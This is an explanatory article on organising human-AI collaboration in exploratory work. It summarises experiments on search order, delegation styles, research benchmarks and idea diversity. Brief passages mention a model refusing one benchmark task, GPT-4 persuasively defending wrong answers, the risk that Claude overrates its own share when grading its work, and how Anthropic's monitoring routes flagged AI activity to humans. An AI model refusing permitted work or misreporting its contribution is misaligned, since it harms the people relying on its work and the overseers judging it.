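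Rounds of questions can become less productive because few useful changes remain or because the team is tired. Suppose the first round leads to eight useful changes, and each later round to half as many as the one before. Four rounds give 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 changes, and at that rate continuing forever would add only one more. Stopping is sensible if few ideas remain, but a tired team could produce the same figures with plenty of ideas left. A quick way to check is to give the list to someone who hasn't seen it. If that person's first round produces seven or eight changes, the team had tired while there were still many useful changes to find.

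### Assemblages, and Raisch's reply

The other letter, *An Assemblage Perspective on Hybrid Agency* (Gehman, Glaser and Merritt, 2024), questions the model's terms using the idea of an assemblage, which comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Jane Bennett later defined assemblages, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, as "ad hoc groupings of diverse elements" in which no one kind of element can determine what happens. On this view, agency, the capacity to bring something about, belongs to the grouping and not to any one member.

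On this view, the table at the start of the section is too tidy. The eggshell candidates depended on the contractor's charge per tonne, the records the company happened to have kept, and a centrifuge bought years ago for another purpose. It is hard to say whether the engineer or the AI "defined" the problem of making two products. *Reassembling Agency* (2025) applies related ideas to science by looking at how researchers debate and arrange what counts as their own work and what as the machine's. It treats AI as a continuation of long-standing scientific practice, not a break with it.

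The perspective is more useful to process designers as a warning than as a method. Two firms that both say they use autonomous search may differ in so many other ways that one can learn very little from the other's results. A company can't assign influence, but it can decide who may edit the brief and who sees the candidates first, and an experimenter can vary both.

Raisch (2025) answered both letters in *Hybrid Problem-Solving with Large Language Models*, which discusses how people solve problems with systems such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. These systems matter to the dispute because they have made another round much easier. A person can put a new question to a chatbot in a sentence, whereas a new question for a purpose-built prediction model could require new data and weeks of work. Eicke and colleagues' objection therefore applies to far more of the work people do with AI now than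 it would have ten years ago.

### Simulations of separate and sequenced tasks

In all three of Raisch and Fomina's processes, the AI either contributes early or works alongside people throughout. A person can also search first and have the AI continue, as many people seem to do when left to themselves. In the last of three surveys in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the most common routine (39.1% of participants) was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT, and then work further on the result. The surveys recorded habits but didn't compare the results of different orders.

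Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, compare the orders in a simulation. Two agents, a "human" and an "AI", each work through a chain of steps, and each step either succeeds (1) or fails (0). An agent looks back at its K most recent steps, takes a weighted average, and its next step is

1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K) ≥ 0.5, and otherwise 0,

where x₁ is the oldest of those steps and x_K the newest. The human agent gives more weight to recent steps (1, 2, 3 and so on), while the AI agent weights them all equally. Suppose both look back on two successes followed by two failures. The human's average is (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3, so its next step fails. The AI's average is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so its next step succeeds.

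Success therefore tends to lead to more success and failure to more failure. The AI agent stays in good and bad runs for a long time, while the human agent leaves both sooner. Each agent's score is the share of its steps that succeed, and the joint score is the average of the two.

In modular tasks, the agents work on separate parts and pool the results. The joint score is highest when the AI's chain is about five times as long as the human's and each of the human's steps depends on only a few earlier ones. Under these conditions, the mixed pair outscores two humans or two AIs on the same task, so the human and the AI complement each other. The gain comes entirely from giving each the part that suits its memory. If the human's part depends on many earlier steps, a very long AI chain can still produce a good score, but only by compensating for the human's part.

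In sequenced tasks, the second agent inherits some of the first agent's steps as its own history. When the AI goes first, the human uses only the last few. The gains shrink once the human inherits more than about twice as many steps as the AI looks back on. Even when AI-first pairs do well, the AI generates over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human uses.

When the human goes first, the result depends on how well the human did. After a good start, the AI preserves and extends the successful run, and these pairs achieve the highest joint scores in the simulation. After a poor start, the AI repeats the human's failures, and an agent that chooses at random does slightly better because it ignores the human's work. This case is the closest the simulation comes to AI replacing a person.

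Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that AI should follow a strong human instead of leading, whereas the usual practice is for the AI to produce options for people to choose from. Their comparison is biased toward this conclusion because they sort the human-first runs by how well the human did, and the human's score is half of the joint score. Scores in this model cluster around 0.5. If the human half scored 0.9 and the AI half scored 0.5 because it gained nothing from what it inherited from the human, the joint score would still be 0.7. They don't sort the AI-first runs by how well the AI began, so part of the gap comes from comparing good starts with average ones.

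The model counts a tie, an average of exactly 0.5, as success. This can favour either agent, although Sen and Jakkaraju say it favours neither. Four random steps can form 16 equally likely histories. The AI's average ties on six of them and the human's on two, so the AI's next step succeeds after 11 of the 16 and the human's after only 9. With three steps, the human has the advantage. In their worked example, the AI inherits three successes and three failures and then succeeds at seven of its eight steps, but it would fail at all eight if ties counted as failures.

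Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge other limits. In their model, search uses no resources and the AI averages its past decisions, which real AI systems don't do. They also haven't yet simulated two humans or two AIs in sequence, so they can't show that a mixed pair is better than either for sequenced tasks. The model doesn't distinguish between local and distant solutions, so it can suggest which order works better but can't test Raisch and Fomina's predictions about what kind of solution each order produces.

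### The same idea on company takeovers

Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the human-first order on real data. They took 33,860 corporate takeovers and used the earlier half to predict how share prices would react to the announcements in the later half. In the expert-first version, they chose five deal characteristics that are important according to theory, and a statistical method refined a formula for each of the ten possible sets of three. In the machine-first version, the method searched all seven available variables and their 21 pairs. In a "novice" version, nobody selected anything at any stage.

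The baseline for each version was a simple forecast that every deal would earn the past average. The expert-first formulas had errors 0.17% larger than the baseline's, the machine-first formula 0.19% larger and the novice formula 0.28% larger. Nine of the ten expert-first formulas had smaller errors than the machine-first one, but only three of those differences were statistically significant.

The order matches the simulation, but this is weak support for a rule about people and AI. Every version did worse than the simple forecast. No manager took part, and in the machine-first version the statistical method replaced the manager who would have picked from the AI's output. The test does give quite believable evidence for a more modest finding, that a short list of variables chosen with some knowledge of the subject carried over to new cases a little better than a long list chosen without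 it.

### Evidence for the three predictions

To test Raisch and Fomina's model directly, researchers would run all three processes on the same problem, compare them with unaided people, and measure how distant, local or recombined the solutions were. The closest experiments cover parts of this.

There is some evidence against the prediction about distance. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) describes a crowd challenge in which solutions from people working without AI were more novel but less valuable than those people created with AI. The prediction could still be right, because novelty isn't quite the same as distance from what one company knows, and people guided the AI with their prompts, but it no longer looks safe to assume.

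The closest experiment to interactive search is a word game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to find a hidden word. After each guess, they saw how close its meaning was to the target, along with the best guess so far. Some groups contained only people, some only agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5, and some both. The mixed groups found good guesses faster than the all-human or all-AI groups and kept their guesses varied. The AI agents used a wider vocabulary when they played with people, and people made more unique guesses when they played with AI.

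That is good evidence that exchange can help a search without narrowing it, which is part of what must be true for the model to hold. But the game had one right answer and gave a score after every guess, and nobody could redefine the problem. It measured how well and how widely the groups searched, but not whether they recombined anything, because each guess was a single word.

Recombination also does not require much exchange. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes and improves scientific programs by searching through many versions. The researchers told it to combine the best parts of existing methods, two at a time. Eleven methods for merging datasets on gene activity in single cells gave 55 hybrids, and eight methods for forecasting COVID-19 gave 28. These are the numbers of possible pairs (11 × 10 / 2 and 8 × 7 / 2),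 so the system could try them all.

The result is consistent with the model, in which interactive search promotes recombination but need not be the only thing that does. It suggests that the exchange is worth the effort when people don't yet know what to combine or how to judge the results. In this case, people had already supplied the methods to combine and a score for ranking the hybrids. The egg company had neither, and nobody would have thought to pair "centrifuge" with "collagen supplement" until a conversation had made both seem relevant.

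The prediction that sequential search leads to more local solutions appears to have the least evidence of the three, for or against. A company could test it fairly easily by giving one group of staff the AI's analysis of its records and another group the same records without the analysis. A panel would then rate how far each group's solutions were from the company's existing business.

### Choosing a process and noticing when it fails

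Until better tests exist, the model is most useful for matching the search process to what a company lacks. Autonomous search suits a company that keeps having the same ideas, if it can find someone qualified to judge unfamiliar ones. Sequential search is more useful to a company with years of unread records. Interactive search takes the most staff time and makes the most sense when people suspect they are working on the wrong problem.

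The people matter as well as the problem when choosing an order. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* summarises a field study by Raisch and colleagues at a multinational drug company. They adjusted procedures, training, incentives and decision rights to fit employees' thinking styles. Sales performance improved where the arrangement fitted the person, but arrangements that ignored thinking style could make it worse by disrupting work and causing conflicts over roles. The study didn't compare the three kinds of search, but its results are a reason not to impose one kind on everybody. People may not keep to an imposed kind anyway, since consultants in one experiment developed their own working styles.

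Whichever process a company chooses, its failures are easier to see if each member of staff writes two things down before the AI produces anything: the problem in one sentence, and the solutions they would suggest. If the managers end an autonomous search by choosing a solution already on those lists, the search has taken the company no further than its staff's own ideas, whatever else the AI proposed. A sequential search has failed if the AI's analysis only rewords the original problem sentence, or if it changes the sentence but the staff still solve the old problem. If the sentence is the same after ten rounds of conversation in an interactive search, the process was probably just a slower autonomous search.

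## Decide who sets the tasks and who carries them out

After choosing an order of search, people still have to settle who decides what to do in each part and who decides how to do it. At the egg company, deciding what to do might mean choosing between separating the membrane next and getting a price for the plastics filler. If the membrane comes next, deciding how to separate it includes choosing a machine and the number of trial batches. A person can make both decisions, share them with the AI, or hand over one or both.

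People often decide who sets the tasks without noticing, by how they word a request. An engineer who types "What would it cost to adapt our centrifuge?" is giving the AI one task from a plan, while one who types "Solve our eggshell problem" is also leaving the AI to make the plan.

### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

In the best-known experiment on delegating work to AI, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic assignments. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues measured each consultant's starting ability, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then a leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They first reported the results in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

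The researchers gave the consultants two kinds of assignment. One was to develop a new product and plan its launch. The other was a brand strategy case in which the right answer depended on reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Because the researchers set the tasks, the consultants controlled only how to carry them out, including how much to leave to GPT-4.

*What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), a summary from Harvard's D^3 institute, where several of the researchers work, gives the published figures. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. (The working paper had put the gain in quality above 40%.) On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of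 those who also had the introduction to prompts. The two AI groups average about 65%, about 19 points below the group without AI, and this is the drop people usually quote.

GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed what was in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. Someone who gave it the spreadsheet and read the interviews themselves could have used its skill with numbers and avoided its mistake. But they would have needed to know which part to give it, and the short introduction to prompts evidently didn't teach people that. The researchers call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

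How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose GPT-4 saves £200 of a consultant's time on every task, and a wrong recommendation costs £20,000. On tasks like the brand case, 19 extra wrong answers per hundred would cost an average of £3,800 per task. Ignoring any gains in quality, using GPT-4 for everything would then save money only if fewer than one task in nineteen were like this. A company can estimate its own proportion by having staff do a sample of tasks with and without GPT-4.

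The percentages themselves are now history. A current model might well find the clue in the interviews, and would presumably fail somewhere else.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Consultants given the same AI don't all use it in the same way. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier experiment, studied 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on a complex business problem, and analysed nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it, or about 20 each. In their account for Fortune (2026), they describe three styles, which they call cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators. ("Centaur" is narrower here than in chess, where it covers any team of a person and engines.)

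| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they worked | Continuous dialogue with the AI | Used the AI for selected parts | Handed over the whole task |
| Who decided what to do | Both | The person | Mostly the AI, within the brief |
| Who decided how | Both | Mostly the person | The AI |
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Accuracy | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
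| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lower |
| Skills gained | Using AI | Their own field | Neither |

Self-automators finished fastest, and their work looked polished. Centaurs kept control of the analysis and judged the AI's contributions for themselves. The researchers think this protected them from mistakes the AI stated confidently. Cyborgs were much more involved than self-automators, but that didn't always protect them, partly because GPT-4 could argue persuasively for a wrong answer when they asked it to check its work.

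So a manager can't judge delegation by how busy someone is with the AI or how convincing the result sounds. The cyborgs did well on both but were less accurate than the centaurs.

### Did the style cause the result?

The consultants chose their own styles, so the people in each group may have differed from the start. A consultant who doesn't know how to solve a problem has more reason to hand it to the AI than one who already does.

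Suppose that style makes no difference, and that strong consultants get the right answer 85% of the time and weaker ones 60%. The percentages in the table imply about 34 centaurs and 66 self-automators. If 24 of the centaurs and 20 of the self-automators are strong, the centaurs will average about 78% and the self-automators about 68%. This ten-point gap is caused entirely by who chose which style. These accuracy figures are invented, but they show why a ranking of the three groups isn't enough to justify telling everyone to work like a centaur.

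The results also depend on the task. On a problem that GPT-4 handled well, self-automators might have been just as accurate as the others, and quicker. With a current model, that would be true of many more problems. The findings on skills are also limited, because one assignment gives people little time to learn. They are probably best read as a record of what each group practised. Centaurs practised analysis, cyborgs practised working with AI, and self-automators practised very little.

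Harvard D^3 suggests that the most valuable professionals may be those who can switch between styles. That makes sense if the frontier is jagged, but sorting each person into one style doesn't test it. The kettle company could test it by having each member of staff work on three briefs, using a different style for each, with a rota to ensure that every brief was tackled in every style. This would compare the styles rather than the people who prefer them. Measuring effects on skills would need a longer trial, in which separate groups each kept to one style for some months and then worked without AI. In the Geneva field study, arrangements that ignored people's thinking styles could make results worse, so it would be worth recording how each person does as well as the average.

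### How one AI laboratory divides its research

The companies that build AI are among the first to use new models on exploratory work, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how it divides that work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

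IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% in the title. Staff collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded each one on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

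When Claude "leads" a task in this sense, it decides how to carry out a high-level request, but a person has usually decided what the task is. Claude's share also depends on how one counts tasks. If a researcher spends the morning choosing a question and Claude runs nine experiments on it in the afternoon, Claude has led nine of the ten tasks, even though the researcher's choice determined all nine. Claude also both investigated and graded the tasks, so any tendency to overrate its own part could have affected the results at both steps. Having people regrade a few hundred of the tasks would be an easy way to check for this.

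The 26% figure doesn't show whether delegation improves the results. METR examined that question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. As Globaia summarises the review, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers rather than working autonomously, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. So most of the benefit probably did not come from the 26% of work that Claude led.

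### Deciding how, when the problem is fixed

It is harder to measure how well people and AI make decisions than to measure which of them decides. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI and human experts choose experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret, but they published a similar one as an example. In the example, the task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as accurately as possible.

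Each job had two roles, to separate the choice of experiments from skill at programming. A "Researcher", either a person or the AI under test, described an experiment in words. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until the job had used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor or 120 hours had passed.

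The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt's score became the human baseline.

The main measure is how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score:

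compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ AI's hours

The score in question is the worse of the AI's and the expert's final scores. If the AI passes the expert's final score after 16 hours and the expert took the full 40, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. If the AI does worse and the expert passed its final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The researchers combined runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

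Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempts. The comparison is indirect for the newest models, because a direct one would give a model that overtakes the experts early no credit for how much further it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and multiplied the result by Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts. If one model were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts and the next were twice as efficient as that model, the next would get a multiplier of 3.

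The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. However, the scoring gave the experts an advantage, because it used only the best human attempt on each task but averaged six runs of the AI. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

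This is strong evidence that AI can take over the "how" of some research, at least where a score quickly shows whether an experiment worked. It doesn't show that people should withdraw, because TasteVal tested people and AI separately but never together. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have done better or worse than either alone.

One difference between experts and models suggests that a person could help by asking for repeat runs, which takes no programming skill. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments. If a score moves by 0.3 between identical runs, a gain of 0.2 is no reason to change direction.

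### What happens without a score

One of the smaller experiments in TasteVal is closer to exploratory work than the paper's headline result is. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the AI that its work would be scored but not how, and gave it no scores along the way. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, though a loss of about half is plausible. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the test doesn't show how they would have done without them. Without the scores, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly.

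Similarly, an AI asked to "improve" a product concept at the kettle company would have to guess what counts as an improvement. If the staff don't give it a measure, they leave that decision to the AI too. They should at least ask which measure it is using before it does a week's work.

TasteVal also gives some idea of how adventurous the delegated work was. An AI labelled 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final answers. Some tuned a known method and others combined published components or modified one, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either: 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified. The results are therefore not a case for leaving invention to people. Perhaps 40 hours of computing on a well-defined task gives nobody much reason to invent.

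The benchmark's division between Researcher and Coder tests the effect of separating decisions from execution. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The single agent cost about half as much ($101 a run instead of $190) and trained three times as many models. But it scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to chase improvements that were only noise. An organisation that separates the two roles can therefore expect to pay more without necessarily getting better results. It may still want to separate them so that a person can read a written description of each experiment before the work starts.

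### Deciding what to work on

The evidence that AI can choose the problem is much weaker. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 review of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, includes an experiment on choosing the next step within a project, which lies somewhere between "what" and "how". According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic gave Claude records of research sessions up to just before the researcher took a wrong turn. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 improved on the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%.

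These cases come only from moments when a person went wrong. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. At 64%, Claude would improve on about six of those. If it also chose a worse step in one in ten of the other 90, it would make nine good decisions worse, and replacing the researcher with Claude would do more harm than good. The result therefore supports consulting Claude when a project seems stuck more than it supports letting Claude direct the whole project. Anthropic itself cautions that Claude has not yet shown it can choose which problems matter most.

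Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests that question more directly. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time when it reasoned at greatest length. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points either way, so the result is hardly distinguishable from chance.

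People don't find this easy either. The researchers' first preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement improved after they discussed their scores and the designers kept only the confident ones. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. So the benchmark measures whether AI agrees with experts on the pairs where experts agree with each other. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was worth more.

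If experts agree so little, one senior person's choice of project isn't obviously better than an AI's. But choosing a project also commits money and decides whose problem gets attention, so it takes judgement as well as prediction. For now, it seems sensible for people to make that choice and to ask the AI for projects they haven't thought of. How much they let the AI decide about carrying out the project can then depend on whether there is a trustworthy score. If there is, as in TasteVal, the AI can run many experiments before anyone needs to intervene, but otherwise people need to look at the work much more often.

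### Signs that people have delegated too much

The easiest sign for a manager to check is the first message. If most conversations in a sample of twenty begin with the entire brief pasted in and end when the AI gives its first full answer, staff are working as self-automators, whatever the official process is. This may be sensible on a routine task, but on an exploratory one it usually means that nobody has thought about which parts the AI is likely to get wrong.

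Approval time is another clue. A 9,000-word report takes about 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so if the person responsible approves it after six minutes, they can have read only about a sixth of it. They may also be unable to say why the team dropped the second-best option, or what result would have changed the recommendation. Anyone who had directed the work could answer both questions in a meeting.

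Delegating the choice of tasks is harder to notice because it happens gradually. An AI finishes a job and suggests three follow-ups, someone clicks on the first, and a month later the project is mostly follow-ups. To check for this, the team can list its last twenty jobs and note who suggested each one. If the AI suggested most of them and nobody can remember turning one down, the AI is in practice setting the agenda.

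At a larger scale, people see only what other software selects for them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week for further checks, and that roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to a person. That may be enough, since automated checks deal with the rest, but a company in that position should also have people read some records at random. Otherwise it will learn only about the problems its software already ranks highly.

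### Keeping people's skills

AI can also hide a loss of skill. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 improved the work of consultants who scored in the lower half of the starting assessment by 31%, and that of the upper half by 11%. If the two halves would have scored 5 and 6 out of 10 without GPT-4, they would score 6.55 and 6.66 with it. The gap would shrink from one point to about a tenth of a point, which is good for the clients, but a manager could no longer tell from the work who understands it. If the weaker consultants then stopped learning, or the stronger ones got worse, the finished reports might look the same for years.

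The only way to find out is to have people do some work without AI. This needn't add much time. If a task takes eight hours unaided and six with AI, ten tasks take 60 hours with AI and 62 if one of them is unaided, about 3% more. The unaided tasks should be ordinary ones chosen at random, and the company should compare each person's results with their earlier ones. These tasks also give the company an up-to-date measure of how people perform alone, which it needs anyway to judge whether the joint process is worth keeping.

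Katherine Kellogg, a management professor at MIT who worked on both consultant studies, recommends building some of the practice into the tools. According to MIT Sloan, her suggestions include questions that people must answer before they start a conversation with the AI, and displays that show how uncertain its answers are. She thinks workflows and training matter most for novices. The study did not test this advice, since the consultants worked as they liked.

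A good default question is what the person expects the answer to be. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes no improvement. The benefit is easier to see for a person. Someone who writes "I expect about 300 buyers in the trial" before asking the AI has made their own judgement and will find out whether it was any good.

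A company can let some skills lapse. If AI writes reliable code for a laboratory's robots, the chemists probably don't need to remember how. But people have usually learned to choose good problems by spending years working on other people's and noticing which ones produced nothing useful. A trainee who hands all of that work to an AI may save a lot of time but never acquire the judgement that the company was counting on people to supply. Nobody has followed the consultants for long enough to know whether this happens, so it would be prudent to let trainees carry out some projects from beginning to end, even when the AI could do them faster.

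## Generate candidate solutions without narrowing their range

The kettle company will launch one product from its next round of ideas, so a pool of a hundred ideas is worth about as much as the best one in it, provided that someone recognises it. A dull idea takes up only the time needed to read it. In routine work such as monthly sales forecasting, by contrast, the average error matters because the company uses every forecast.

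The best idea in a pool can be better because the ideas are better on average or because they vary more. AI usually raises the average quality, but in many experiments it also makes the ideas more alike.

### The best of many

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is

μ + σ × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected largest value among n random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises slowly, from 1.16 for five draws to 2.51 for a hundred.

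Suppose people working alone score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI raises the average by 0.37 but cuts the standard deviation by 20%.

| Number of ideas | Best idea, people alone | Best idea, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.38 |

The higher average produces the better top idea when there are five ideas, but the wider spread does when there are a hundred. The two are equal at about 20 ideas, where 0.2 × eₙ = 0.37.

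The 20% is only an illustration, and the break-even point is very sensitive to it. If the spread fell by 30%, the break-even point would be about six ideas, and if it fell by 10%, more than 5,000. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) is the source of the 0.37, which is the gain in finished proposals for individuals using AI in a large field experiment at Procter & Gamble. In that experiment, the gap between the best and worst of five ideas was about the same with AI as without. If the spread doesn't fall at all, AI helps however many ideas there are.

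However, the AI-assisted proposals in that experiment were more alike in meaning, which could matter to a company that pools many people's work. Similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together. If customers won't pay a subscription for hot drinks, twenty subscription ideas are all worthless. When the qualities of any two ideas in a pool have a correlation of ρ, the expected best becomes

μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × eₙ

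A correlation of 0.36 makes the square root √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, which has the same effect as reducing the spread by 20%, even though each idea is as unpredictable as before.

### The circular-economy challenge

Real ratings for this calculation come from the crowd challenge run by Boussioux and colleagues, in which human ideas were more novel and AI ideas more valuable. In early 2023 the researchers invited people on Freelancer.com to propose businesses for the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of throwing them away. Each entrant received $10 and the winner $1,000. The challenge drew eligible solutions from 125 people.

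They also gave the brief to GPT-4, sometimes telling it to answer as a particular kind of solver or as a famous expert. They then drew 234 solutions at random, 54 by people and 180 by GPT-4. Each of 300 evaluators scored 13 solutions without knowing their source, which gave 3,900 ratings of each quality.

The researchers prompted GPT-4 in two ways. In independent search, they sent the same prompt many times, starting afresh each time. In differentiated search, they asked for one solution after another in a single conversation and told GPT-4 to make each different from the ones before. The table gives average scores out of 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

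| | Solutions | Novelty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 3.50 (0.51) | 3.35 (0.34) |
| GPT-4, independent | 90 | 3.30 (0.39) | 3.51 (0.22) |
| GPT-4, differentiated | 90 | 3.47 (0.34) | 3.53 (0.24) |

Independent search probably scored lower on novelty because each fresh start draws on the same set of likely answers, so the most likely ones recur. In a single conversation, GPT-4 can refer to its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. This raised the average novelty of its ideas without reducing their value. But it did not widen the spread, and evaluators were still about six percentage points more likely to give a human idea the top novelty score.

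GPT-4's ideas scored 0.18 higher for value on average, but their standard deviation was 0.11 smaller. Dividing the first figure by the second (before rounding) gives an eₙ of 1.58, so the break-even point is about eleven ideas. The best of 50 ideas would score about 4.11 if people wrote them and 4.04 if GPT-4 did. This fits the study's finding that GPT-4's ideas were no more likely than human ones to get the top score for value. The break-even point is a rough estimate because each solution's score averages only about 17 ratings, so some of the spread is disagreement among evaluators.

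Under the same assumptions, GPT-4 would have to generate about 2,500 differentiated ideas to make up for its narrower spread and match the most novel of 50 human ones. At the study's cost of $0.037 per idea, this would cost less than $100, but reading them at two minutes each would take 83 hours. The conversation might also stop producing new ideas long before it reached 2,500.

The 2023 working paper called GPT-4's ideas AI solutions, but the published version, by Boussioux and colleagues, calls them "human-AI solutions" because people guided GPT-4 with prompts. The experiment is closer to comparing people against AI alone than to testing people working with AI. The published version reports higher overall quality for the human-AI solutions, but evaluators earned a dollar each time their quality score matched the most common one, which may have encouraged them to favour safe ideas. In *Generative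 AI & Creative Problem Solving*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues multiplied novelty by value and found no significant difference between human and human-AI solutions, either on average or among the top solutions.

### When everyone takes ideas from the same AI

The best-known evidence that AI narrows what people produce comes from short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get story ideas from a language model and had others write without them. The 600 people who evaluated the 293 stories found those written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

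This creates an incentive problem. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who learn AI ideas improve their ratings have a reason to use them more, which may make stories as a whole less novel. A company that rewards employees for their individual suggestions gives them the same incentive, so each suggestion may improve while the company receives many versions of the same idea.

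An experiment with 644 writers suggests that the narrowing depends on when writers receive AI suggestions. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers for metaphors about experiences such as their most boring class. One group worked without AI. A second received five ready-made metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote their own metaphor, then received five suggestions for explaining it.

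To measure variety, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each metaphor's embedding with the average embedding of the others in its pool. A higher score means the metaphors in the pool are more alike.

| | No AI | AI supplies the ideas | AI explains the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
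| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Both pools narrowed when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed about as varied as without AI when people had the idea first. Even then, AI made the wording of the explanations more alike. This matters less to the kettle company than having a narrower range of ideas to choose from, because it can rewrite the descriptions.

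Ready-made ideas also helped weak metaphors most. For native speakers, they raised scores for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. For non-native speakers, only the bottom fifth gained. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI improves the weakest work but not the best. That fits the results for non-native speakers, but native speakers' best metaphors improved too. The study also tested only one small task with a 2024 model, and a product idea has to satisfy far more constraints than a metaphor.

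### Whether newer models vary more

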